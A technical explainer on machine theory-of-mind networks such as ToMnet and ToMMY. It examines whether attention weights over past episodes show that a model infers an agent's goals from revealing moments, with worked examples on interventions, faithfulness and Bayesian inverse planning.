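# Using attention weights to check whether a model attends to the moments that reveal another agent's goals

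## How a model predicts another agent from its past, and what attention weights are

Machine theory of mind is a branch of machine learning that builds models of other agents. These models use the past behaviour of a person, a robot or another program to predict what it wants or will do next. The name comes from psychology, where theory of mind means the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Work on the same problem in games is usually called opponent modelling. Many of these models store the other agent's past behaviour and draw on it through attention, which gives each stored moment a numerical weight. Anyone with access to the network can plot the weights, and researchers often offer the plots as evidence of how the model reached its prediction. If the weight is high at the moment when the agent revealed its goal, the model seems to have inferred the goal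 from that moment, but checking whether it did requires understanding what the weights are.

The *observer* is the model, and the *actor* is the agent it watches. The observer receives *past episodes*, which are complete earlier runs of the actor's behaviour, and then the *current episode*, an unfinished run that it must make a prediction about.

*Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ToMMY, an observer with an attention-based memory, and gives the example of an actor that prefers balls of one colour. The actor passes through three rooms in a row. In the first, it picks up a ball of its preferred colour, say red. In the second, it ignores balls of other colours because it already has the one it wanted. It finishes at a goal in the third. Suppose that there are four colours and that a past episode lasts 100 steps. An ideal observer starts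 by giving each colour a probability of one quarter. The actor's turn towards the red ball raises the probability of red, the pick-up makes red almost certain, and the long walk afterwards adds almost no information. A *revealing moment* is a time step whose observation changes what an ideal observer should believe about the actor's goal, and this episode has very few of them.

### One vector for the whole past

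Much later work starts from ToMnet. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced this network and trained it to predict the behavior of actors it had not been trained on. ToMnet has three parts. A character net reads an actor's past episodes and produces a short vector summarizing what is distinctive about the actor. A mental state net reads the current episode so far. A prediction net combines both results with the current state of the world and outputs probabilities for the actor's next move, the objects it will end up taking, and the places it will visit.

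The character net contains an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector it recomputes at each step from the previous hidden state and the new input. An LSTM adds learned gates that control what enters this state, so it can retain information over many steps.

In the goal-inference experiments with complete past episodes, each time step of an episode $\tau_j$ passes through an image-processing network and then into the LSTM, whose output ToMnet reduces to a vector of two or eight numbers. Call the whole procedure $f$. The character vector is the sum over all the past episodes:

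$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j} f(\tau_j)$$

This works well for simple preferences. Rabinowitz and colleagues placed actors in small mazes with four objects, gave each actor a strong preference for one object, and let it plan the best route. After seeing a single past episode, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that roughly matched the actor's real behaviour. In a harder version, ToMnet saw only isolated moments, one from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with more moments. When the character vector had only two numbers, the vectors for actors that preferred the same object were in the same region of the plane.

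Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the actors a high penalty for moving, so these actors usually went to the closest object. When an actor made one long detour to a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the actor would seek the same object again from anywhere in a new maze. When an actor took a short walk to the nearest object, ToMnet made the less confident prediction that the actor would again take something nearby. How informative a pick-up is therefore depends on the population of actors, and ToMnet had learned this.

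A short summary is enough when the evidence is a count. In the simplest ToMnet experiment, the actors moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities, and the best possible estimate of those probabilities depends only on how often the actor has made each of the five available moves. The red ball, by contrast, occupies only one step in a hundred. The LSTM must carry its colour through all the steps after the pick-up, and the sum then merges it with information from the other episodes. The character net also produces its summary without access to the current episode, so it cannot select the parts of the past that are relevant now. Nguyen and colleagues criticise ToMnet for this compression, arguing that it quickly loses information about the distant past, which makes rare and widely separated events hard to reason about.

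The same group's earlier work shows that the point has limits. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) also compressed the past into one vector, but they averaged where ToMnet sums. They tested their network and ToMnet on actors that fetched a key and opened a door of their favourite colour. Both networks predicted the preference precisely, because the past episodes displayed it so clearly. One vector can evidently hold a colour preference, but how much information it loses must depend on how long and cluttered the past is and on what else the vector has to represent.

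Single-vector summaries remain in use. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the ToMnet design to teams with several members, and *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes low-dimensional representations of an opponent's policy as a popular approach. Single-vector summaries make a model harder to inspect, because after the episode vectors are summed, the result doesn't show which time step each piece of information came from.

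### Reading from a memory with attention

The alternative is to store the moments separately and look them up when a question arises. The memory usually has one slot for each time step of each past episode. Each slot holds two vectors, a *key* that the network uses for matching and a *value* that contains the content to return. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) used such pairs to answer questions about films. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key contains the film and the relation "directed by", and the value contains the director's name. A question about who directed the film resembles the key, so the network can retrieve the name even though the question doesn't contain it.

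An observer does the same with behaviour. From the current episode it computes a *query*, a vector $q$ that plays the part of the question. It compares $q$ with every key $k_i$, turns the resulting similarity scores $s_i$ into weights $w_i$, and returns the weighted sum $r$ of the values $v_i$. With cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, the three steps are:

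$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k_i \rVert}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\beta}}, \qquad r = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The middle formula is the *softmax*, which makes every weight positive and the weights of one read sum to 1. The number $\beta > 0$ is the *temperature*. A low value concentrates the weight on the best match, and a high value spreads it out. The $w_i$ are the *reading weights* that researchers plot. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) made the read deliberately blurry, so that it involves every slot to some degree. A small change in the query or in a key then produces a small change in the output, so ordinary gradient-based training can teach the network how much to read from each slot.

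The invented memory below illustrates the arithmetic with three slots. In each value, the first number represents evidence that the agent likes red, and the second represents evidence that it likes blue.

| Slot | Stored event | Similarity to the query | Value (red, blue) | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actor walks across the first room | 0.2 | (0, 0) | 0.15 | 0.001 |
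| 2 | Actor picks up the red ball | 0.9 | (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.992 |
| 3 | Actor passes a blue ball in the middle room | 0.4 | (0, 1) | 0.23 | 0.007 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are $e^{0.4} = 1.49$, $e^{1.8} = 6.05$ and $e^{0.8} = 2.23$, which add up to 9.77. Slot 2 gets a weight of 6.05/9.77, or 0.62, and the read returns (0.62, 0.23), mostly red with some blue. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities give (0.99, 0.01).

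The height of a peak thus depends on the temperature as well as the match. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 one slot's weight can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times another's. In a memory of 100 slots, even a perfect match could then receive no more than about 7 per cent of the weight. The weights are also relative. They sum to 1 even when no slot is relevant to the question, so some slot will still have the largest weight.

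Conventions differ between networks. Graves and colleagues multiply the similarity by a "key strength", the inverse of a temperature. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) leaves out the normalisation and divides the plain dot product $q \cdot k_i$ by the square root of the key's dimension. Without the normalisation, a long key vector can get a more extreme score than a short one pointing the same way.

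"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer computes a query, a key and a value at every position in a sequence, then replaces each position's vector with one built from an attention read over the other positions (or only the earlier ones). A single read can therefore connect any two positions directly, whereas in a recurrent network a signal has to pass through every step between them.

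Each layer runs several such reads, called heads, in parallel. The encoder of the original transformer had six layers with eight heads each, which makes 48 separate sets of weights for one input, so describing the model's attention requires choosing among them. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable, and they printed examples of the weights in an appendix. Later experiments on attention as explanation gave reasons to doubt this.

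Recent opponent models still process the past this way. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, study a game in which two agents compete for food on a grid while fog hides everything beyond a short distance. A transformer attends over the current observation and up to 50 earlier ones, and outputs a map of where the opponent is probably heading. To test whether the playing agent used this map, Petran and Edelkamp replaced it with zeros after training. In one setting, with thick fog and scattered food, this reduced the average number of items the agent collected against the opponent it had trained with from 3.33 to 2.23. They caution that an all-zero map is also an unfamiliar input, which may account for part of the drop. The test checks whether the agent uses the finished prediction, but doesn't show which past observations the prediction was based on.

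*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses a longer history, with room for about 375 hands of a six-card variant of poker, and trains a transformer to predict whether the opponent will fold, call or raise. Each entry in the history also includes running frequencies of the opponent's folds, calls and raises. The newest entry therefore summarizes everything before it, much like a ToMnet vector, so the model can predict correctly without drawing on any particular earlier hand. Outside games, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) describes a model of a human driver that uses attention twice, once over past states and once over the seven surrounding vehicles.

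### From a peak in the weights to a claim about the model

This report examines the inference that if a model's attention weights peak at the moment that reveals an agent's goal, the model infers the goal from that moment. Nguyen and colleagues draw this kind of conclusion from a plot of ToMMY's reading weights. Researchers also draw it about language models. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports high attention on the sentences of a story that give a character a false belief, and concludes that the model "is explicitly using the causal hinge".

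That short argument conflates three claims: one about which moments get the most weight, one about what information attention retrieves, and one about what the prediction depends on.

The *weight mass* on a chosen set of slots is the sum of the reading weights on those slots. Anyone who has the network and the input can calculate it and get the same result. In the three-slot example at a temperature of 0.5, the pick-up has a weight mass of 0.62.

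The information a read returns depends on the values, which are not used to compute the weights. Suppose the encoder had failed to record the colour, so that slot 2 held (0, 0). The weights would be the same and the plot would still peak at the pick-up, but the read would return (0, 0.23), with nothing to indicate red. A read can also return the right answer from a moment that seems irrelevant. If an LSTM wrote the slots, the value stored for a step in the middle room may still contain the colour of the ball that the actor picked up earlier.

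Attention weights alone do not show what the prediction depends on, because the layers after the read may make little use of what it returns. They may also get the colour from somewhere else, such as a ToMnet-style summary kept alongside the memory. Testing this requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the input, the memory or the network's internal state, to see whether the prediction changes with it. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) studies transformers that continue number sequences. Its attention maps show weight on earlier numbers that the hypothesised rule does not need. Since a nonzero weight does not imply that the prediction needs the number, the study uses the maps only to display the pattern and tests the rule by intervention.

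Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning and *plausible* if it convinces people. A faithful explanation of the observer's prediction correctly states what the prediction depends on. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that a plausible explanation may convince people even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

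Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could tell from sensible-looking highlights when to trust it, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. In their high-stakes example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of the reasons for it.

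Two of their rules apply to reading attention weights. A test of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of an explanation's quality nor human-made labels of the right answer, since both bring in ideas about what the model ought to do. A list of revealing moments is a set of such labels, because it states what an ideal observer would learn from. If a network puts much of its weight on those moments, its weights agree with the ideal observer, which is evidence of plausibility. If an observer wrongly predicts blue because it relied on the ball in the middle room, a plot that peaks there is a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would look like a failure when checked against the list.

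Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a testable claim about which parts of the input matter, and do not conclude that such plots are worthless. They expect no method to be faithful for every model and every input, so they propose judging whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Attention weights might therefore be a good guide to a particular observer in short episodes with a single pick-up, but a poor one in long episodes where information about the colour has spread to many slots.

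## The ToMMY network: reading weights offered as evidence

ToMMY (Theory of Mind with MemorY) is the clearest case of a network whose designers used attention weights in this way. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on tasks where the layout of the rooms determines which moments are revealing, and then plotted its attention weights. ToMMY computes these weights at three stages, and the published plots do not all show the same stage. A plot's strength as evidence depends on how the stage it shows affects the prediction.

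### From past episodes to a prediction

ToMMY receives each past episode $j$ as a sequence of states $s_j^t$ and actions $a_j^t$. Two LSTMs read the sequence, one from the first step to the last and the other in reverse:

$$\overrightarrow{h}_j^t = \text{LSTM}_{\rightarrow}\big([s_j^t, a_j^t],\, \overrightarrow{h}_j^{t-1}\big), \qquad \overleftarrow{h}_j^t = \text{LSTM}_{\leftarrow}\big([s_j^t, a_j^t],\, \overleftarrow{h}_j^{t+1}\big)$$

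At step $t$, the forward state can contain information from any step up to $t$, and the backward state from any later step.

ToMMY uses the forward states twice. It takes the last one from each past episode, passes it through a small feed-forward network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron), sets any negative numbers to zero (the ReLU function) and averages over the episodes:

$$e_{\text{char}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{past}}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} \text{ReLU}\big(\text{MLP}(\overrightarrow{h}_j^{T_j})\big)$$

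This character embedding is a single vector for the whole past, much as in ToMnet, and ToMMY keeps it alongside the memory. Another LSTM reads the current episode. Its input at each step includes $e_{\text{char}}$ and the actor's latest state and action, so each hidden state $h_q^t$ combines what the actor is doing now with a summary of how it behaved before.

The forward states also fill the memory, which has one slot for each step of each past episode. A slot's key can be any function of the forward state, but Nguyen and colleagues used the forward state itself in their experiments. The basic version of ToMMY also uses it as the value. A variant, Bi-ToMMY, stores the forward and backward states together as the value, and in both versions a slot contains information from more than its own time step.

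ToMMY reads this memory with ten queries at once. It encodes the present state of the world as a vector $z$, measures the cosine similarity between $z$ and every hidden state of the current episode, and keeps the ten most similar. These hidden states are the queries $q_1, \dots, q_{10}$. Each query then reads every slot, using cosine similarity and a softmax with temperature $\beta$ as before. If $w_{m,jt}$ is the reading weight that query $q_m$ gives to step $t$ of past episode $j$, the retrieved vector is:

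$$\bar{v}_m = \sum_{j,t} w_{m,jt}\, v_j^t$$

The result is ten queries and ten retrieved vectors. Another small network takes $z$ and one query $q_m$ and outputs a score $\delta_m$ for how much that event matters to the present prediction. A softmax over the ten scores gives the re-focusing weights $\alpha_m$, and ToMMY combines everything into one vector:

$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{\delta_m/\beta}}{\sum_{m'} e^{\delta_{m'}/\beta}}, \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\,[\bar{v}_m, q_m], \qquad M = 10$$

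The square brackets join two vectors end to end. The re-focusing weights already sum to 1, so dividing by $M$ only makes the vector ten times smaller, which later layers can undo.

The prediction heads, the output layers of the network, receive four vectors joined together:

$$e_p = [\,e_{\text{mental}},\; h_q^{T_q-1},\; e_{\text{char}},\; z\,]$$

The network has four heads, which predict the actor's preference or goal, its present intention, its next action, and the places it will visit. Training minimises the unweighted sum of their prediction errors. No term in that sum rewards attention to any particular moment, so if the reading weights favour the pick-up, the network learned this pattern by learning to predict.

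Of the heads' inputs, only the retrieved vectors $\bar{v}_m$ come from the memory read. The character embedding comes from the same past episodes, so if the actor prefers red, the embedding may already contain that fact. It reaches the heads directly and also influences them through the last hidden state $h_q^{T_q-1}$ and the ten queries, which are produced by an LSTM that takes the embedding as input. A trained ToMMY could therefore predict red correctly without its heads using the retrieved vectors.

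### Selection, reading and re-focusing

If the current episode is 30 steps old and the memory holds 500 slots, ToMMY computes 30 similarities to select its queries, 5,000 reading weights (ten queries times 500 slots) and ten re-focusing weights. The three sets cover different events and have different effects.

| Weights | Events they cover | What sets them | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
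| Selection | Every step of the current episode | Cosine similarity to the present state | Pick the ten events that become queries |
| Reading | Every step of every past episode | Cosine similarity between a query and the keys | Mix the stored values into one retrieved vector per query |
| Re-focusing | The ten selected events | A learned score for each event, given the present state | Scale each query together with the vector it retrieved |

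Only the order of the selection weights matters. The ten most similar events enter the calculation on equal terms, and the rest are dropped. Ordinary gradient-based training cannot pass a learning signal through this selection, so as the equations stand, nothing trains the similarities to pick useful events. Training does change the vectors they compare, but for other reasons. The re-focusing weights can receive a learning signal, and they can reduce the influence of a poorly chosen event.

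The reading weights and the re-focusing weights act together on the past. Substituting one equation into the other gives the part of $e_{\text{mental}}$ that comes from memory:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j,t}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\, w_{m,jt}\Big)\, v_j^t$$

The expression in the large brackets is the overall weight of one past step. It averages the ten reading weights on that step, giving more weight to queries with high re-focusing weights. A plot of a single query's reading weights omits the re-focusing weights, so it could show a peak for a query whose re-focusing weight is close to zero.

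### Predicting a preference in the light-room environment

Nguyen and colleagues tested ToMMY in a grid world with several adjoining rooms. A light is on only in the actor's current room, and the observer sees only the lit room, so it cannot see what happens in a room after the actor leaves.

The actors follow a script. At each step, an actor intends to find an object, go to it or pick it up, and acts on that intention by turning left, turning right, moving forward or picking something up. It sees a three-by-three or five-by-five square of cells in front of it. To find an object, it guesses a position, walks there, and guesses again if the object is missing. Once it has seen an object, it believes the object is still there until it finds otherwise.

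In the preference task, the actor collects its favourite coloured ball in the first room and ignores the other balls on its way to a goal in the last room. Nguyen and colleagues trained the observers on three-room episodes, then tested them on current episodes with three rooms and with five. The past episodes always had three rooms. They trained each network four times and published the means and standard deviations as bar charts, without the exact values. In both tests, the versions of ToMMY predicted the preference better than ToMnet did, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the memory.

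This comparison supports their explanation less firmly than it may seem, because the observer also sees the actor pick up its favourite ball in the first room of the current episode. After that, the current episode alone is enough to work out the answer. Accuracy in the later rooms therefore depends partly on how well a network retains what it saw earlier in the same episode. ToMMY has an advantage there unrelated to past episodes, since its heads receive ten earlier hidden states from the current episode. The observer needs past episodes only until the pick-up, and the bars for the first room combine the steps before and after it.

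The versions of ToMMY in the comparison differ in whether the values include backward states and in how training balanced the actions. None removes only the memory read, so the better accuracy is a result for the whole design, and the charts don't show how much of it comes from the memory. The group's earlier results are a reason for caution, because an averaged vector like $e_{\text{char}}$ was enough to predict the colour in the 2022 key-and-door experiments, where Nguyen and colleagues used only three past episodes. The light rooms are harder, but only a version without the read would have shown how much harder they are for such a vector.

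The results on actions are more mixed. ToMMY did better than ToMnet when the actor was about to change direction, and Bi-ToMMY could do better still. Nguyen and colleagues argued in the 2022 paper that forward moves are easy to predict from the current episode, whereas turns depend on the individual actor. If that holds here too, the gain on turns suggests that ToMMY makes better use of the past. Picking up an object is a rare action, and only the networks trained with what the 2023 paper calls "action-based episodic memory" learned to predict it. This is a store of training examples that balances how often each action appears, and it is separate from the memory that the queries read. The charts include ToMMY with and without this store but ToMnet only without it, so they do not show whether ToMnet would have learned to predict pick-ups with it.

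### A false-belief task with three rooms

The other task concerns *false belief*, in which an agent acts on a belief that is no longer true. Psychologists study it with the Sally-Anne test. Sally leaves a toy in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must work out where Sally will look. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a grid-world version for ToMnet, in which an actor saw its preferred object, walked away to a subgoal and then returned. Sometimes the objects swapped places before it returned, either within its view or outside it.

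Nguyen and colleagues consider that version easy and add more events for the observer to track. Their actor starts in a *key room*, where it sees where the keys are. It then crosses a *ball room*, which contains only distractions, and reaches a *box room*, where the colour of the box determines which key it must fetch. While the actor walks back through the ball room to the key room, the keys may swap places without its knowledge.

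When the actor re-enters the key room, the light comes on and the observer can see where the keys are now. The actor sees only a few cells ahead and may still be heading for the old position. To predict its path, the observer needs the colour of the box and the initial position of the keys, both of which are in the current episode. Past episodes contain no information about the goal in this task, although they can help with other things, such as inferring how far the actor can see.

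The observer must predict the actor's *successor representation*, a map of the places the actor will visit in which near-future visits count for more:

$$SR_\gamma^{(t)}(s) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\sum_{t'=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{t'}\, I(s_{t+t'} = s)$$

Here $I$ equals 1 if the actor is in state $s$ at that step and 0 otherwise, and $Z_t$ makes the map sum to 1. Nguyen and colleagues used discount factors $\gamma$ of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.5 the map mostly reflects the next two or three steps, and at 0.99 it mostly reflects about the next hundred. They compared the predicted and true maps using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. ToMMY's maps were closer to the truth than ToMnet's, though this result also appears only in a chart without printed values.

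A lower divergence does not show that ToMMY tracks false beliefs. An observer that remembered the colour of the box but ignored the swap would also predict better than one that remembered neither, because it would know which key the actor wanted. Nguyen and colleagues used a more direct test in their 2022 paper. They calculated how much the actor's future path differed between episodes with and without a swap, and checked whether the networks' predictions differed by a similar amount. For actors with a three-by-three view, the correlation with the true difference was 0.929 for ToMnet and 0.936 for the group's own network; for a nine-by-nine view, it was 0.850 and 0.864. An observer that ignored swaps would fail this test even if it predicted ordinary routes well. The 2023 paper does not report such a comparison for ToMMY.

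### The plot of weights over past episodes

To illustrate the preference task, Nguyen and colleagues plotted reading weights against past steps, on an axis that runs to about 200. Each of the many curves shows the weights at one moment in the current episode, from its start to the pick-up at step 45, and is coloured by that moment. Red dots mark the peaks, the background shows which room the actor was in, and a dashed vertical line marks the past pick-up. The weights are higher where the actor was in the first room, with a high peak at the past pick-up.

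The vertical axis runs from 0.0016 to 0.0026, so the highest weight is about 1.6 times the lowest. Even ten slots at the top of the scale would together hold only 2.6 per cent of the total weight. The weights in one read sum to 1, so their average is one divided by the number of slots. If the plotted range covers all the weights, the memory had between 385 and 625 slots.

The range also limits how selective the read can be. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lowest and highest weights and $u$ the average. The share of the total weight that would have to move to make the spread perfectly even is largest when every slot has either weight $a$ or weight $b$, and it then equals

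$$\frac{(u-a)(b-u)}{(b-a)\,u}$$

With $a = 0.0016$ and $b = 0.0026$, this is never more than about 12 per cent, whatever the number of slots. At least 88 per cent of the read is therefore the same as a plain average over everything in memory, which is similar to the single-vector summary that the memory was meant to improve on. The rest may still matter, because later layers can amplify a small but consistent difference, and the stored vector at the pick-up may be unlike the others. But the plot is more consistent with a network that slightly favours the first room than with one that picks out a single event.

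### The plots of weights within the current episode

For the false-belief task, Nguyen and colleagues plotted two examples, both from just after the actor returned to the key room. The plots show the selection and re-focusing weights over the current episode. They omit the reading weights over past episodes, which makes sense because past episodes do not reveal the goal in this task.

In one example, the selection weights lie between about 0.0080 and 0.0095. The two highest belong to events in the box room and the key room, but some of the ten selected events come from the ball room. Re-focusing reduces the weight on the ball room events, and the new weights range from nearly zero to about 0.2, compared with 0.1 each if they were equal. Nguyen and colleagues call this a weak correction.

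The other example needed strong re-focusing. Its selection weights range from roughly 0.0125 to 0.0143 and rise in the ball room, where nothing relevant happened. The weights of the ten selected events differ by less than 4 per cent. After re-focusing, they range from about 0.05 to 0.25 and are highest in the key room and the box room.

The re-focusing weights are better evidence than the selection weights. They come from a network that training could adjust for this purpose, they vary much more, and they scale part of what the heads receive. The weight on the box room is particularly informative because resemblance to the present is a less obvious explanation for it. The actor is standing in the key room at the time of the prediction, so a network that favoured moments resembling the present would also favour the actor's first visit there, but the box room contains different objects. However,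 the heads may also be able to get the colour of the box and the original position of the keys from the last hidden state of the current episode.

### The conclusion and the evidence for it

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the plot of reading weights that the model "correctly attends to moments that express the actor's preference". They go further with the false-belief plots, concluding that ToMMY understands whether the actor may have a false belief.

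The first conclusion has some support. The layout of the task determines which moment is revealing, so the researchers did not have to choose it after seeing the weights. Nobody told the network which moment it was. The other rooms also contain balls, so a network that responded to coloured balls in general should have shown similar peaks there. ToMMY also predicted preferences better than ToMnet, as expected if the memory helped. If "attends to" means only that the weights are higher at those moments than elsewhere, the plot supports the claim for the case it shows.

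This is only one case, though, and Nguyen and colleagues give no score over many episodes, such as the average weight mass on the pick-up or the share of episodes in which the peak falls there. They do not explain how they chose the three examples they plotted. Each moment in the current episode also produces ten reads, and they do not say which read the curves show or whether the curves are averages.

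They also give no baseline. All the plotted queries come from the first 45 steps of the current episode, when the actor is in the first room looking for a ball. ToMMY finds slots by similarity, and the most similar past steps are those in which the actor was also in the first room looking for a ball. The query from step 45, when the actor picks the ball up, should likewise resemble the past pick-up. Similarity alone could therefore produce both the raised weights and the peak, even in a network that had never learned that the colour of the ball matters. The choice of steps is reasonable, because this is the period in which the observer needs the past. But distinguishing a network that has learned the colour matters from one that only matches similar situations requires a query whose surroundings do not resemble the revealing moment, for example one from the second or third room.

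Without the value of the temperature $\beta$, the small peaks can be read in two opposite ways. The ratio of two weights depends on the difference between their similarities, divided by $\beta$, so a ratio of 1.6 means a difference of about $0.49\beta$. At a temperature of 1, the similarities would differ by 0.49, a quarter of the cosine's full range, so the network would distinguish the pick-up clearly and the softmax would flatten the result. If the temperature were 0.1, they would differ by only 0.05, and the query would match nearly everything in memory about equally well.

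The most serious gap is that Nguyen and colleagues did not intervene on the events that receive the weight. They did not change the colour of the ball in a past episode, delete the slots around the pick-up or replace the learned weights with equal ones, so their results cannot show whether the predicted preference would have changed. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) later ran a test of this type on a different kind of observer. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* describes their model of simulated pedestrians, in which past behaviour affects the predicted destination only through explicit estimates of what the pedestrian wants and believes. When they replaced the estimated preference with one for another type of activity, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that suited it. ToMMY has no single channel of this kind, because it also computes a character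 embedding separately from the same past episodes. Deleting the pick-up from ToMMY's memory would leave that embedding unchanged.

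## Deciding in advance which moments reveal the goal

Most recordings of behaviour contain no event as decisive as the pick-up in ToMMY's preference task, and an analyst who looks at the weights first can usually find a reason for wherever they peak. The analyst can explain a peak at a turn as the choice of a route, and a peak on a step where the actor stood still as hesitation. If a past episode of 100 steps contains 12 events that could explain a peak, the analyst might count a hit whenever the peak falls within two steps of one of them. As long as the events are far enough apart that these ranges don't overlap, they cover 60 of the 100 steps, so a peak at a random step would be a hit 60 per cent of the time. If the analyst had named one moment beforehand, a random peak would be a hit 5 per cent of the time.

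Researchers therefore have to list the moments before they see the weights. They also have to fix the width of the window around each moment in advance, along with the question the moments should help answer, because an event can be informative about one thing and useless for another. ToMMY's four prediction heads share the same reads from memory. A past turn unrelated to the actor's favourite colour may still indicate how far the actor can see, which helps to predict its next move. Weight on that turn would be wasted only if the network had to predict nothing but the colour.

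### Layouts, annotators and ideal observers

The designer of a simulated environment can decide what the actor wants and where it has to commit to a goal. Doering and colleagues built their pedestrian simulator for this reason. Recordings of real people have no labels for beliefs and desires, and without them nobody can tell whether a network infers a desire or only recognises a behaviour that usually accompanies it.

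Designers who build a scenario know the actor's goal for certain, but they are less certain which moments reveal it. They usually label the event that confirms the goal, such as picking up the red ball, while the evidence may start earlier. An actor that turns towards the red ball has already revealed much of its preference. If it walks past a blue ball on the way, that is evidence against blue, although a log of events would show nothing at that step. A network whose attention weights peaked during the approach would score badly against a list that contained only the pick-up.

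People can mark the revealing moments in recordings that didn't come from a simulator. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, showed people videos of a reaching movement and told them to stop the video as soon as they knew which of two objects was the target. Viewers can also rate the possible goals at fixed points. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, made short animations of an agent moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused each one at a point they had selected as informative, and had 16 participants rate how likely each goal was. If the ratings change sharply between two pauses, something revealing happened between them.

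Annotators who know how an episode ends may give different answers from those who don't. Baker and colleagues showed another 16 participants the longest version of each path, then asked which goal the agent had in mind at an earlier point. These ratings were less certain overall, but this may be partly because the new instructions described the agents' decisions as poorly understood. It is sensible to give annotators the same information as the network, which is past episodes in full and the current episode only up to the moment of prediction.

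Annotators also differ in what they expect. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how a robot called HERB would reach for a bottle, and got five different movements, each with its own reason. So annotators may disagree about whether a swerve reveals the goal, since some may have expected it.

An ideal observer replaces the annotator with a calculation. The usual method is *inverse planning*: write down how an actor with a known goal would choose its actions, then use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the actions to the goal. Let $C_g(s,a)$ be the cost of the best route to goal $g$ that starts with action $a$ in state $s$. The standard assumption is that the actor prefers cheaper routes but sometimes errs, which a softmax over actions expresses:

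$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\lambda C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\lambda C_g(s,a')}}$$

The number $\lambda > 0$ sets how reliably the actor takes the best action. After $t$ actions, the posterior probability of each goal is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of everything the actor has done:

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_{k-1}, g)$$

Dividing by the sum over all goals makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a junction has two exits, and the wrong one makes the route two steps longer. The actor takes the right exit with probability 0.8 when $\lambda = 0.69$ and 0.98 when $\lambda = 2$. The same turn is much stronger evidence in the second case, so $\lambda$ also has to be fixed beforehand, preferably by fitting it to the actors' behaviour.

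### How much each event reveals

Suppose an actor has one of two equally likely goals, A and B. It takes four steps along a corridor that leads to both, makes two turns and picks up an object. Each turn has probability 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.2 if it is B. The pick-up has probability 0.98 if the goal is A and 0.02 if it is B.

| Event | Probability under A | Probability under B | Evidence for A (bits) | Posterior for A | Uncertainty left (bits) | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
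|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four corridor steps | same as B | same as A | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First turn | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Second turn | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Pick-up | 0.98 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

The odds make the posterior easy to follow. They start at 1 to 1, and each turn multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives 16 to 1. The pick-up multiplies them by 49, for a total of 784 to 1. The *evidence* in an event is the base-2 logarithm of this multiplier:

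$$\text{evidence} = \log_2 \frac{P(a \mid s, A)}{P(a \mid s, B)}$$

The *uncertainty* is the entropy of the posterior, $H = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$. It equals 1 bit when two goals are equally likely and falls towards zero as one of them becomes certain.

The pick-up carries almost three times as much evidence as the second turn but removes less uncertainty, because little uncertainty remains by then. If the pick-up had come first, it would have removed 0.86 bits and the two turns together only 0.13. A third measure is the relative entropy of the new belief with respect to the old one, which is how far the belief has moved. It is 0.28 bits for the first turn, 0.12 for the second and 0.08 for the pick-up. The most revealing event is therefore different under each of these three reasonable measures.

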